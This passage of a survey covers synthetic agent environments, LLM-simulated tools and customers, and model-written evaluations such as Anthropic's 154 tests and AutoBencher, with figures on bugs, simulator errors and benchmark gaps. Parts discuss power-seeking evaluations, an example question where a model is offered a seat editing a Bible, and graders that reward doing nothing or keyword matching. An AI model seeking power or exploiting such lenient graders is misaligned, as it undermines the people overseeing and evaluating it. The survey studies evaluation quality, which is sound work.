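The pipeline runs each component as soon as GPT-5 has written it. If the component crashes, a separate model call summarizes the error and GPT-5 tries again, up to five times. More than 85% of the databases, sample data and programs worked at the first attempt, and 100 environments cost about $57. But the criteria for "worked" are lenient. A database passes if fewer than 10% of its tables fail, and a program passes if the server starts, responds to a health check and lists its tools. If no attempt passes, the pipeline uses the best one.

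*CrossEnv* (2026) uses stricter tests, which check that a tool for reading data returns the right information without changing anything, and that a tool for changing data makes the intended change.

Bugs are common as a result. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 inspect 100 of the environments. The models found bugs in 74% and 83% of them, respectively, and judged that bugs blocked 14.0% and 11.5% of the tasks. In their own inspection, the researchers attributed 44% of the bugs to unusual inputs that the code did not handle and 14% to operations that broke the database's rules. Even so, only about 4% of training attempts ended in an environment error. The models may also have missed some bugs. When people checked 80 unrepaired web environments for *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, they labelled 1,286 defects, about 16 per environment, although web pages offer more places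 for defects to occur.

Agent World Model does not check whether tasks can be solved, so it keeps both hard tasks and broken ones. Each of the three student models never solved 24% to 28% of its training tasks, which Wang and colleagues present as evidence that the tasks are challenging. But if bugs block 12% to 14% of tasks, as many as half of the unsolved ones could be impossible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 62.6% of the tasks, but 69% of those that need eleven or more calls were solved by neither it nor GPT-5.1. Determining how many of the unsolved tasks are sound would require checking them individually.

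Wang and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models with GRPO on 526 of the environments and evaluated them on three outside benchmarks. BFCLv3 tests function calls, many of them in a single turn. τ²-bench extends τ-bench with a telecom domain, and MCP-Universe uses real online services.

| Test | 4B before | 4B after | 8B before | 8B after | 14B before | 14B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv3 | 54.92 | 64.50 | 53.83 | 65.94 | 61.25 | 70.18 |
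| τ²-bench | 15.83 | 22.57 | 26.44 | 33.45 | 36.69 | 39.03 |
| MCP-Universe | 6.15 | 6.70 | 6.70 | 11.17 | 8.38 | 12.29 |

Every score rose, even though nobody had designed the environments for these benchmarks. However, most of the BFCLv3 gain came from easy items. The 8B model improved by 26.7 points on tasks with few calls and by 1.1 points on the hardest group. One likely reason is that the researchers required every model to work through two general tools, one that lists the available functions and one that calls them. The trained models had already practised with these tools, while the untrained ones had to learn them during the test.

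The 8B model's score for recognizing when not to call a function also fell, from 76.42 to 70.80. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to a reward that always encourages tool use.

Variety in the environments seems to matter a great deal. Training on only ten environments made the 4B model much worse than no training, while 100 brought substantial gains and 526 did better still. *ScaleEnv*, which builds and tests its tools and databases before assembling any tasks, also reports that adding environments helps more than adding tasks to existing ones.

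### EnvScaler

*EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) fills the database first and then asks a model for a challenging task that fits it. The paper argues against working backwards from a sequence of tool calls, which it says often gives poor tasks and a single reference solution where several would be valid. RandomWorld's tweet task supports the claim about poor tasks. Having a single reference solution is a problem when the grader compares the agent's calls with it, but a pipeline can start from a sequence and still grade only the final state. A drawback of EnvScaler's method is that a task written from a database comes without a run that proves it solvable.

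EnvScaler mainly adds a test of how the tools behave. A testing agent, which cannot see the code, makes 100 calls to each environment, including some that should fail, such as deleting a file that does not exist. A checking agent reads the code, the result and the change in the database, then decides whether the tool behaved correctly. Song and colleagues kept the environments that passed more than 85% of these tests, which left 191 of 266. Each environment cost about $1, three-quarters of which went to testing.

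The grading also differs in that a model breaks each task into a checklist and writes a small function to check each condition. The reward is the share of conditions that hold at the end, so an agent gets credit for partial success, but it could also get credit for conditions that were true from the start.

After supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 28.88 to 41.88 on the multi-turn part of BFCLv3, from 38.19 to 44.81 on τ-bench, and from 60.00 to 72.50 on ACEBench-Agent, another test of multi-step tool use. Qwen3-1.7B also improved on all three, but its score on τ-bench's airline tasks fell from 16 to 14.

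Song and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate the environments, and the average scores for correct and robust code were above 8.5. They report that these scores agreed closely with human judgements. Wang and colleagues got a much worse result from the same model, which judged that bugs blocked 46.8% of EnvScaler's tasks. GPT-5.1 put the figure at 57.1%. Wang and colleagues were assessing a competitor, and they do not report a human check of these figures. Both results could be right, because EnvScaler tests whether each tool does what its code should do, and a set of correct tools can still lack the one that a task needs.

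Training results do not establish which environments are better. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the 8B model trained on EnvScaler scored higher than theirs on τ²-bench (39.39 to 33.45) but much lower on BFCLv3 (36.83 to 65.94). They suggest that EnvScaler did well on τ²-bench because it takes its themes from existing task collections that may overlap with τ²-bench. Song and colleagues found that the half of their environments most similar to BFCLv3 was about as useful for that benchmark as the least similar half. This is evidence against Wang and colleagues' explanation, but it comes from a different benchmark. EnvScaler's model may have scored lower on BFCLv3 partly because it had not trained with the pair of general tools.

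### ClawEnvKit

*ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) generates tests for agents like OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that works with email, calendars and files. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced 1,040 environments for $80. The environments use 15 simulated services from Claw-Eval, a benchmark with human-written tasks, so the model mostly had to write tasks, data and scoring rules. The model can also build a new service on request.

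ClawEnvKit adds a grader that the generator does not have to program. The generator chooses from 15 ready-made types of check, such as whether the agent called a certain function or created a certain file, and gives each a weight. This lets a validator inspect the grading rules automatically. It runs 12 structural checks, which confirm, for example, that the weights add up to one and that no rule forbids an action that another requires. It also confirms that the task covers everything in the original request. If a task fails, the generator tries again up to three times before dropping it. A single model call judges whether the task can be solved, without attempting it.

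Well-formed scoring rules can still be poor. In a task about recovering a damaged database, 35% of the completion score depends on whether the answer contains the words "WAL", "journal" and "recovery", all of which appear in the instruction.

Li, Li and colleagues conclude that their tasks match or exceed human-written ones in quality, but the evidence is thin. All the generated tasks are valid, but the validator had already removed any that were not. A judge model rated them slightly higher than Claw-Eval's tasks for clarity (3.54 against 3.38 out of 5) and coherence (0.59 against 0.51 out of 1). The researchers attribute the coherence gap to the judge's lack of access to Claw-Eval's grading code.

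They also examined 52 attempts in which an agent made at least ten calls and still scored below 0.4, looking for correct solutions that the grader had rejected. They found none. The agent used a wrong parameter name in 43 attempts, did not retry after a simulated outage in five, and made other errors in four. This is useful evidence that the grader does not reject correct solutions, but it leaves out agents that solved a task in fewer calls and agents that scored high without solving it. So many wrong parameter names might also mean that some tools were poorly described.

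The scores are a further reason for caution. GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap model, averaged 54.9, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 52.4. Opus completed slightly more of the work but broke a safety rule more often, and a single violation reduces a task's score to zero. Recovery from simulated outages makes up a fifth of the score, and every model got 100% for it.

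## When a model plays the tools and the user

The pipelines described so far run their tools as code, even when that code only returns a random value. A language model can instead simulate a tool by reading its specification and the agent's call, then writing a plausible response. The developer doesn't need to build a database or program the tool, so adding a tool takes little more than describing it.

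The weakness is that no database keeps track of the state. This made-up example returns to the airline:

```
list_bookings(customer: "C-104")
    Flight 212 on 20 May, flight 340 on 2 June

cancel_booking(customer: "C-104", flight: "212")
    Cancelled. Refund issued.

list_bookings(customer: "C-104")
    Flight 212 on 20 May, flight 340 on 2 June
```

Each reply looks fine on its own, but the last one contradicts the second. A simulator has to infer the cancellation from the earlier calls, and it will fail if its prompt omits them or it overlooks them. The agent cancelled the right flight, but now has reason to cancel again or tell the customer that the cancellation failed.

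### SynthTools

*SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into generation, simulation and audit. The generator breaks a field such as financial trading into subfields, then tasks, then tools. It produced about 5,900 tools. The simulator checks the parameters of each tool call and returns an error if they are invalid. Otherwise it writes a reply that should agree with the "metadata", a text description of the starting state, such as a customer's orders. In the audit, another model call judges whether the reply fits the specification and the tool call.

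The paper reports 94% accuracy for simulation and 99% for the audit. The simulation figure comes from two tests. In the first, the simulator imitated 20 ACEBench tools that also exist as working code, and 151 of its 161 replies matched the code's. Most mismatches were minor, such as reporting a different error when a call contained two. In the second, the audit model accepted 3,109 of 3,324 replies from 352 generated tools.

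The 99% is the accuracy of the audit model itself. It judged 698 replies that the researchers knew to be right or wrong, and made nine mistakes. (The paper also reports 680 correct judgements, which would be 97%.) The audit model never accepted a wrong reply. However, the researchers had made up many of the wrong replies, and a simulator's own mistakes may be harder to spot.

Neither percentage measures contradictions like the one in the airline example, because the tests score one call at a time. Errors also accumulate over a long task. One of the paper's tasks, about returning a pair of shoes, needs 19 calls. If each reply had an independent 94% chance of being correct, only 31% of attempts would get 19 correct replies. But the 94% comes from calls the researchers designed to cause trouble. On 498 valid calls with the answer in the metadata, accuracy was 98%, and at that rate 68% of attempts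 would get all 19 right.

### Remembering what changed

*Simulate to Generalize* (Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes SimSAT, a pipeline that starts from the names of twelve domains and generates 65 applications with 1,062 functions, then tasks that use them. A teacher agent attempts each task while a simulator answers its calls. The simulator receives the specification, the task, a profile of the user, and all earlier calls to the same application and their replies. Code checks the format of each reply, and a model checks the reply against the history and returns it for correction if necessary.

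In one example, the agent has to remove everything over $20 from a food-delivery cart. When the agent first views the cart, the simulator generates five products to fill it. The agent removes the ribeye and the salmon, and the next listing shows the other three products with the correct subtotal, tax and total.

Lee and colleagues had a model judge 26,716 simulated replies from successful trajectories, and it found 96.0% of them valid. But most calls do not depend on an earlier change. For the 469 calls that read something the agent had changed, the share judged valid fell to 88.7%, even though the simulator had the history in its prompt.

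The data was still very useful for training. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned seven Qwen models on 13,506 trajectories and tested them on AppWorld, a benchmark with working code behind its 457 functions. Qwen3.5-9B's success rate on the standard test tasks rose from 25.2% to 74.5%. When the researchers repeated the whole process with a simulator that could not see earlier calls, the same model reached 58.7%. Access to earlier calls therefore helped, but about two-thirds of the gain came without it. A student model that imitates a good teacher can probably learn a lot from trajectories with some inconsistent replies, especially after a judge has removed the worst ones.

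SynthAgent, an earlier system, has a different problem with state. According to Lee and colleagues, it stores one reply for each distinct call so that repeated attempts at a task get the same replies. An agent that lists its bookings, cancels one and lists them again would still see the cancelled booking.

### Grounding the simulator in recordings

A simulator can also be consistent but wrong. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Trace2Env, which is meant for systems that developers can no longer run but have recorded trajectories from. A model turns the recordings into a "worldbook" of available actions, observed results and general rules. During a new attempt, the simulator uses the worldbook and keeps a separate record of the current state. If the agent deletes a file, the simulator records the deletion even when the command prints nothing, and a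 later attempt to read the file should produce an error.

The best test of Trace2Env uses ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. An agent attempted 100 tasks inside a simulator, and the researchers then replayed its actions in the real game.

| Simulator | Success in the real game | Success in the simulator | Success when replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a prompt only | 93% | 97% | 3% |
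| Trace2Env | 93% | 88% | 85% |

The prompted simulator looked better than the real game but was almost useless. When the agent used a "put" command that the game does not support, the simulator's output said the tissue box was in place, and all later output was consistent with this error. Trace2Env returned that nothing had happened, and the agent then found the correct command, "move". Many ALFWorld tasks end with placing an object somewhere, so this error may explain much of the collapse. The gap was smaller in SciWorld, a game about science experiments, where 45% of tasks succeeded on replay with the prompted simulator and 60% with Trace2Env.

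Success inside a simulator is therefore poor evidence that an agent's actions would work in the real system. Trace2Env reduces this problem, but it needs recordings, and its simulation of any behaviour missing from them is guesswork.

### The simulated customer in τ-bench

In τ-bench, a model plays only the customer. The original paper used GPT-4 for this role, and several later studies used GPT-4o. The model receives a written instruction that the agent never sees. In one example from Yao and colleagues, the model plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money. The instruction also includes the line "You are in debt and sad today, but very brief."

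The customer and the agent exchange messages until the customer sends a stop signal. The customer sees the conversation but not the agent's tool calls. Because the grader compares the final database with a single correct version, the customer's instruction must specify every choice that affects the outcome. If it left out the payment method, the customer might choose a different card each time, and a correct agent would sometimes fail.

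The grader also gives credit for some attempts in which the agent does nothing, because in some tasks the agent should refuse a request and leave the database unchanged. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), an agent that stops immediately scores 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail tasks. GPT-4o scored lower, at 35.2%, in the original airline test.

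Yao and colleagues also introduced pass^k, which measures reliability as the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. If c of n recorded attempts succeeded, the estimate for that task is C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b attempts from a. GPT-4o's retail score dropped from about 61% for one attempt to about 25% for eight. The researchers treat this drop as inconsistency in the agent, but the customer's messages also vary between attempts and may cause some of the failures.

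### Mistakes that fail or help the agent

Suppose the instruction specifies two bags but the simulated customer asks for only one. An agent that books one bag has done what the customer asked, but scores zero because the database is wrong. The customer may also end the conversation too early. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, checks for calls in which the simulated user gives essential information and hangs up in the same turn.

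*AURA* (2025) reports a manual check of 50 τ-bench airline conversations in which GPT-4o played the customer. GPT-4o departed from its instructions in 11 of them, though not all of these departures affected the result. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports errors in 40% of retail conversations and critical errors in 12%. If a critical error always caused a failure and occurred independently in each attempt, even a perfect agent would pass all eight attempts only 36% of the time.

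Other mistakes make the task easier. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) quotes a simulated phone customer who opens with "I'm John Smith, by the way. My number is 555-123-2002," although the customer had been instructed to wait until the agent asked. In *ARGUS* (2026), 48.1% to 60.6% of the agents' successes with standard simulators came in conversations where the simulator broke its rules, for instance by revealing information early or accepting whatever a struggling agent offered. The agents might have succeeded in many of those conversations anyway.

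Jain and Sandhu kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and changed only the simulated customer. Across 375 tasks in four domains, the agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on which of seven simulators played the customer. Customers who abandoned or changed their goal lowered the agent's success rate by 51.5 percentage points on average. Customers disclosed information too early much more often, but this changed the success rate by only about four points, sometimes up and sometimes down. In successful conversations, the agent made about one fewer tool call when the customer disclosed too early. For training, this means the agent gets full reward with less practice at finding things out. The study ran each task once per simulator, and one model both wrote and applied the rules for judging the customers.

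Simulated users are much more reliable in some tests. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), annotators found critical user errors in only 4 of 194 conversations. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), 4 of 312 user replies were wrong, and GPT-5.5's score varied little when different models played the user (a standard deviation of 2.2 points).

Giving the customer tools also helps. In the telecom domain of τ²-bench, the simulated customer can check the settings on a simulated phone instead of making them up, and critical errors fell to 6%. But tools do not stop a customer from talking too much. Jain and Sandhu found that in 39.7% of all conversations in the same domain, the agent succeeded and the customer had broken the instructions.

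### Comparing simulated users with people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in τ-bench's 165 tasks, with three conversations per task and GPT-5.2 as the agent. They then ran the same tasks with 31 simulators as the customer. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. It succeeded less often with four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' difficulty in following the instructions.

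GPT-4o did not write much like a person. About 49% of its turns were polite, compared with 15% of the human turns, and only 1% were short, compared with 29%. Yet when tasks were grouped by difficulty, the agent's success rate with GPT-4o differed from its rate with people by an average of 9.6 percentage points, the smallest gap among the 16 simulators in the main results. The corresponding gap between groups of people was 8.1 points.

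So a simulator's style is a poor guide to its effect on the score. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) reached the same conclusion after comparing several simulation methods with 483 human conversations, but those conversations came from Zhou's study, so this is not independent evidence. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators tried to pick the real user of a coding agent from pairs of trajectories and chose the simulated one 46% of the time, close to chance. This suggests the simulated users were realistic, but it does not establish that the agents would have scored the same with real users.

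Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, used GPT-4o as the agent and 18 retail tasks, with about 40 people in most groups. They chose three tasks at each of six success rates, from 0% to 100%, based on five runs with GPT-4o as the customer. The simulated average was therefore 50% by design, and the average with American participants was 45.2%. The small difference hides larger ones that partly cancel out:

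| Tasks | Success with GPT-4o as customer | Success with American participants |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest group | 0% | 30.8% |
| Moderate group | 60% | 39.0% |
| All 18 | 50% | 45.2% |

Selection probably explains some of the gap in the hardest group. A task that failed five times may have done so by chance, and would sometimes succeed in further simulator runs. Chance is a less plausible explanation for the fall in the moderate group, though one unusual task could have a large effect in a group of three.

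The results also differed between groups of people. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap between the simulated and human results was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second, a difference that a single simulated score does not show.

Human participants are also an imperfect standard. In both studies they acted out written instructions, which they could misread, whereas a real customer already knows what she wants. In 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators, Seshadri and colleagues blamed the user for 62.2% and 40.0% of the failures, respectively. Some of the lower score with human participants may therefore come from the role-playing.

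Both human studies also used a single agent. They provide good evidence that simulated users change an agent's score, but no direct evidence that simulated users change which of two agents scores higher. A simulator that made every task slightly easier for every agent could leave the ranking unchanged. Zhou and colleagues recommend running a broad comparison with simulators, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people to check the ranking.

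### When the hosted model changes or disappears

When a hosted model plays the customer, it is part of the test. If its owner changes or withdraws it, later researchers can't run the same test, even with the original tasks and code. Seshadri and colleagues ran into this problem when choosing a model from the original τ-bench paper. They considered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Anthropic had retired it in October 2025. GPT-4o will be retired in January 2027.

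Replacing the simulator can shift an agent's score by more than many published improvements. Seshadri and colleagues ran GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks. It scored 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. If an older agent scored 68% with the first customer and a new agent scores 75% with the second, the new agent might be no better. A fair comparison requires running both agents with the same customer, which is impossible if the old agent has also been withdrawn.

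Anyone can regrade saved conversations or train on them, but not use them to test a new agent, because the simulated customer has to respond to what that agent writes. Simulated tools have the same limitation, but tools written as code will keep giving the same replies.

A simulator with downloadable weights is safer because researchers can keep a copy. In Jain and Sandhu's comparison, the open model Gemma-31B followed all its instructions in 84.5% of conversations, at about 1.8 cents per conversation. The best hosted model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, did so in 86.4%, at 5.6 cents. GPT-5.5, as the agent, scored 73.7% with Gemma as the simulator and 79.6% with Gemini, so a benchmark that switches to an open simulator still has to rerun its old agents once.

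## Writing test questions with a model

Many tests need only a list of questions and an answer key, with no environment. In work done at the AI company Anthropic in 2022, Perez, Ringer and colleagues used a model to write 154 such tests (*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, 2023). Most measure tendencies, such as whether a model calls itself agreeable or claims to want power. These questions have no right answer, so the key records which answer matches the behaviour being tested.

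### Anthropic's 154 tests

The generator started with an answer and wrote statements to fit it. For a test of openness, the prompt described an open-minded person and asked for statements that this person would agree with but others would not. A second prompt asked for statements the person would disagree with and produced, for example, "I dislike reading fictional stories." The generator wrote 5,000 statements for each answer. A second model, trained to predict which replies people prefer, then estimated p(y | x), the probability that the intended answer y was right for the statement x. Perez and colleagues kept the statements with the highest probabilities, up to 500 per answer.

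Crowdworkers checked at least 100 examples from each test, with three people judging each example. Across 133 of the tests, they agreed with 95.7% of the labels (another part of the paper gives 95.5%) and rated the examples' relevance at 4.4 out of 5. They also noticed that examples on complex topics were weaker and that most examples tested an extreme form of the behaviour. The filter may have contributed to this, because it sometimes favoured the most typical examples.

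An item can have the right label and still be a poor test. For a test of whether a model shares the philosopher Derek Parfit's views, the generator wrote statements that Parfit would reject, including "I support slavery." Almost everyone would reject that statement, so a model can answer correctly without sharing any of Parfit's distinctive views.

Sixteen of the tests cover risks from advanced AI and use two-option multiple-choice questions. Each prompt to the generator included five handwritten examples. Crowdworkers also wrote versions of the tests from similar instructions. Checkers found the label correct for 93% of the generated questions and 97% of the human-written ones. They rated the relevance of the generated questions at 4.13 and that of the human-written ones at 4.39.

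These checks judge one question at a time. Perez and colleagues also compared overall results for one test of whether models associate occupations with a gender. They expanded a set of 60 handwritten sentences to 3,000, after 40 hours of work on the generation and filtering steps. For all but the smallest model, the estimate from the generated set was within the original set's margin of error and was more precise.

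### Two versions of one test

In October 2024, researchers re-examined the 16 risk tests by giving newer models both the human-written and the model-written versions. The share of answers that matched the tested behaviour differed between the versions by an average of 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. The largest gap was in the power-seeking test, where Claude 3 Haiku chose the power-seeking answer on 25% of human-written questions and 88% of model-written ones. A developer with only one version could have judged the model fairly safe or alarming, depending on which version it was.

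The differences were statistically significant in 14 of the 16 categories. The researchers ran each test four times and compared the averages with Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to vary by different amounts. Repeating the same questions measures the randomness in a model's answers, but not how much the result depends on which questions the writer produced. But each set has hundreds of questions, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 63 points.

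An error in the answer key is a better explanation. The researchers also report that some categories, including power-seeking, had fully inverted answer keys. They do not say whether they corrected the key before calculating the 88%. If they did not, Claude 3 Haiku actually chose the power-seeking answer on 12% of the model-written questions, and the gap is 13 points in the opposite direction. This error could not explain the differences in most other categories, but it makes the most striking result much less certain.

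The generated sets had other faults that a spot check could miss. Some questions appeared more than ten times, and some items had answer choices but no question. In a few items, the generator added a hint such as "PICK THIS" to one of the choices.

The researchers also converted each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and projected the embeddings onto a plane. A straight line separated the human-written power-seeking questions from the model-written ones with 99% accuracy, although the researchers found the two sets hard to tell apart by reading. The sets differed in formality, topic and layout, and all of the human-written questions but none of the model-written ones ended with "Answer:". The 99% accuracy therefore does not by itself show that the sets test different things, and the researchers had doubts about the measure.

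Much of the disagreement was avoidable. The gap in responses fell to 2 or 3 points and separability fell to 70% when the researchers generated new questions with a stronger model, but only after they had extracted the main topics from the human-written questions and asked the generator to cover them. The new questions also came with a new answer key, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the stronger model. Still, the result suggests that many of the original differences arose because the two sets of questions asked about different situations.

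GPT-4o mini, acting as judge, gave the human-written questions an average of 7.2 out of 10, the lowest score of any group, so they should not be treated as the correct version. The original model-written questions averaged 8.1, and the examples that Anthropic's researchers wrote for the generator averaged 7.5. The scoring rules favoured realistic situations over direct questions about preferences, which may have lowered the score of the crowdworkers' questions. Model judges may also be biased towards model-written text. In *CHIMERA* (2026), two such judges ranked science and maths problems by GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro above human-written ones from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark. The problems may have been better, or the judges may have ranked them higher because they resembled typical model-written problems.

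### A revised procedure and a limit test

The researchers then wrote about 180 new questions for each category. They recommend using the most capable model available, which at the time meant GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and used the latter for their final sets. The prompt defines the behaviour and includes five examples chosen at random from a handwritten collection. In one example, the model being tested can accept a seat on the committee editing a new version of the Bible or answer that it should not have so much power.

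Each example also includes a sentence explaining what the question tests, and the generator must write one before every new question. It produces 40 questions at a time, because a model repeats itself less when its earlier questions are in its context. Each batch gets a random extra instruction, called a variant prompt, such as to set the question in a particular historical period or present a moral dilemma. A judge then scores the questions, and the pipeline discards any that score below 7. This raised the average score from 8.1 to 8.5, though some increase was guaranteed because the same judge did the filtering and the scoring. The effect on variety was small, with one measure of diversity rising by 2.9% on average and another falling by 1%.

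The limit test is a more useful check. The researchers give a model the definition of power-seeking and tell it to choose the most power-seeking answer to every question, then repeat the test asking for the least power-seeking answer. If m is the share of answers that the key counts as power-seeking, the response range is

R = m(most) − m(least)

A perfect set has a range of 100%. In the Bible example, the model should accept the seat under the first instruction and decline it under the second. If it gives the same answer both times, the question may be confusing, the choices may be mislabelled, or the model may be refusing to engage. An inverted answer key would make the range negative, so this simple check should also catch the fault in the original power-seeking set.

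With GPT-4o mini as the test taker, the new questions had a wider range than the originals in most categories. The self-awareness tests did badly. Many of their wrong answers required the model to claim human experiences, such as a love of spicy food, which it would not do even when told to. A narrow range can also result from a weak prompt, since automatically optimized instructions widened the range by up to 35 points in some categories.

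The method suits tendencies better than abilities, because telling a model to know as much as possible does not give it new knowledge. Passing shows only that a model understands the choices and can pick either one, not that its usual answer predicts how it would act with real power. Developers generate multi-turn scenarios partly to get better evidence of what the model would do.

### Questions the writer could not answer

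Perez and colleagues expected their approach to work poorly for tests of ability, because the writer of such a test usually has to know the answers. A writer can get around this by using information that the test taker lacks. For example, a writer can multiply 83 by 97 and then ask for the two factors of 8,051, which is a much harder problem. RandomWorld used the same method. Its program stored the result of a chain of tool calls before GPT-4o wrote the instruction.

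*AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4 Turbo sources and tools for writing test questions. For history, economics and science, the model received Wikipedia articles. For maths, it wrote Python code to calculate each answer. For other languages, it wrote questions in English and used a translation system to translate them. The models taking the test received only the questions.

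AutoBencher also searches for topics that models find difficult. In each of eight rounds, GPT-4 Turbo proposes five topics and writes 50 questions on each. Weaker models answer them, and the writer sees their accuracy before proposing more topics. For the knowledge subjects, a topic counts as important enough if its Wikipedia article has at least 500,000 views. The pipeline finally picks the topic with the highest value of

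J = novelty + difficulty + 10 × separability

Difficulty is the error rate of the best model. Separability is the average distance between the models' accuracies and their mean. Novelty is one minus the rank correlation between the models' actual accuracies and those predicted from existing benchmarks, so it is high when the new questions rank the models in an unexpected order. One run costs about $15.

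Giving the writer Wikipedia articles made the questions much harder. On the economics questions written from the articles, the best of 17 models had an error rate of 32.1%. GPT-4 Turbo was one of the 17, so it must have missed at least that share, even though a slightly different version of it had written the questions. When Li and colleagues took the articles away from the writer, the best model made no errors and the median model scored 95%. Human checkers judged only about 3% of the economics answers wrong, so bad labels explain little of the difficulty. The label error rate was 5% overall and about 7% in history and science.

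A question can be poor even if its answer is correct. One published item asks for a byproduct of Henry Ford's decision to raise wages, and the expected answer is that his workers could become customers. Lower staff turnover is also a correct answer, but a grader comparing answers with the key would probably reject it. Two published maths questions under the heading of dependent events are about independent ones, such as rolling a die and then tossing a coin. Both have correct answers, so the label check would pass them.

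Li and colleagues also had people use Wikipedia to write questions on the topics AutoBencher found. The table gives the best model's error rate on these questions, on AutoBencher's, and on human-written questions from MMLU, a standard exam-style benchmark.

| Subject | MMLU | People writing on AutoBencher's topics | AutoBencher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 5.6% | 13.0% | 32.1% |
| History | 10.3% | 26.9% | 44.0% |
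| Science | 40.0% | 26.8% | 47.5% |

Topic choice accounts for part of the difficulty in economics and history. The rest comes from the questions themselves, which may ask about more obscure details or be less clear. In other languages, AutoBencher's questions were much easier than an existing human-written set. The best error rate was 11.3% on AutoBencher's questions, compared with 60.6% on the human-written ones.

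The novelty score should be interpreted with caution, because a test full of random errors would also produce a surprising ranking. Two checks suggest that random errors don't explain the rankings here. Fresh questions on the same topic gave almost the same model accuracies, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98. Questions that people wrote on these topics also produced rankings unlike those of existing benchmarks.

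### Questions from documents

*Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (Majurski and Matuszek, 2025) describes a pipeline that generates questions from documents without searching for difficult topics. The pipeline splits a document into sections, and a model lists the topics in each. For every topic, the model writes a question, an answer, and an explanation of why the answer is right. Given a paragraph about the war between Britain and France in the 1750s, Llama 3.3 wrote a question about the year in which French ships successfully defended the fortress of Louisbourg, with 1755, 1756, 1757 and 1758 as the options. The answer, 1757, is in the paragraph, which the model taking the test does not see.

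To test whether such questions measure the same thing as human-written ones, Majurski and Matuszek took 100 passages from each of 12 datasets that already had questions. They combined the questions of five generators and compared models' scores on them with scores on the original questions. The two rankings of models had a correlation of 0.91 for multiple-choice questions but only 0.61 for open-ended ones, although the researchers conclude that their findings hold for both formats. The original questions were not entirely human-written, because for most datasets a language model had reworded them to make sense without the passage and had written the wrong answer options.

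A strong model is not always the best generator. With multiple-choice questions, the model ranking from Llama 4 Maverick's questions had a correlation of 0.92 with the human ranking, compared with 0.80 for GPT-4.1's questions. GPT-4.1 mini wrote questions so easy that every model scored close to 100%. Some generators added so much detail to make a question clear that the answer became easier to find.

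Majurski and Matuszek then used textbooks to recreate six subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and checked 120 of the questions by hand. They judged that 111 had a correct answer and 104 were fully supported by the source text. One faulty question asked what "the text" implied about the coating on the Statue of Liberty, although the test taker would have no text. If 7.5% of the questions lack a correct answer, a perfect model might score only about 92.5%, and small differences between strong models would mean little. The researchers consider the method unsuited to the most capable models.

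Giving a model a document mainly lets it write questions about facts it does not know. The document helps less with writing problems that require deeper reasoning than the model can manage. Code and answers chosen in advance help more with these, but only when the problems are easier to construct than to solve.

Checking may also be easier than solving. In *UQ* (2025), models from o3-mini to o3 improved faster at judging answers to hard questions than at answering them. This supports using a model to filter questions that it could not answer reliably. However, in *Less Is More* (2026), GPT-4o acted as such a filter and approved every question in the final set as requiring information from two different manuals. A human annotator checked 50 of them and agreed on only 23, partly because the annotator applied a stricter standard. Ten of the 50 were unanswerable.

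### Good answerers and good writers

Stronger models generally write better questions, but the relationship is loose. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) had models write questions and then criticize one another's. Of GPT-4o's 44 questions, 84.1% survived criticism, compared with 18.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 100% for GPT-5.2. GPT-4o did this well despite solving only 7.5% of the problems in AIME 2025, an American maths competition. The correlation between the models' ranks as writers and as answerers was 0.69. A question that survives may still be flawed, since the critics may all miss the same error.

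The experiments in *Automatically Generating Hard Math Problems from Hypothesis-Driven Error Analysis* (2026) suggest that more capable models also write substantially harder maths problems. *League of LLMs* (2025) found an exception in programming, where o3-mini did well on other models' questions but wrote some of the easiest ones.

*Ask-E* (2026) tests question writing as a skill in its own right. A model succeeds if exactly one of two solvers answers its question correctly. The solvers can be weaker than the question writer, so the method can be used to supervise a very capable model without an even better one. It still requires a reliable way to decide which solver is right.

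### Comparisons with human-written benchmarks

*BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the recent comparisons, covers nine sets of questions. The researchers summarized the topics and terms of four existing benchmarks in computer science, medicine, maths and reasoning about other people's beliefs. Six to eight models then wrote new questions from each summary without seeing the originals. Ten to twelve models answered the resulting 16,669 questions.

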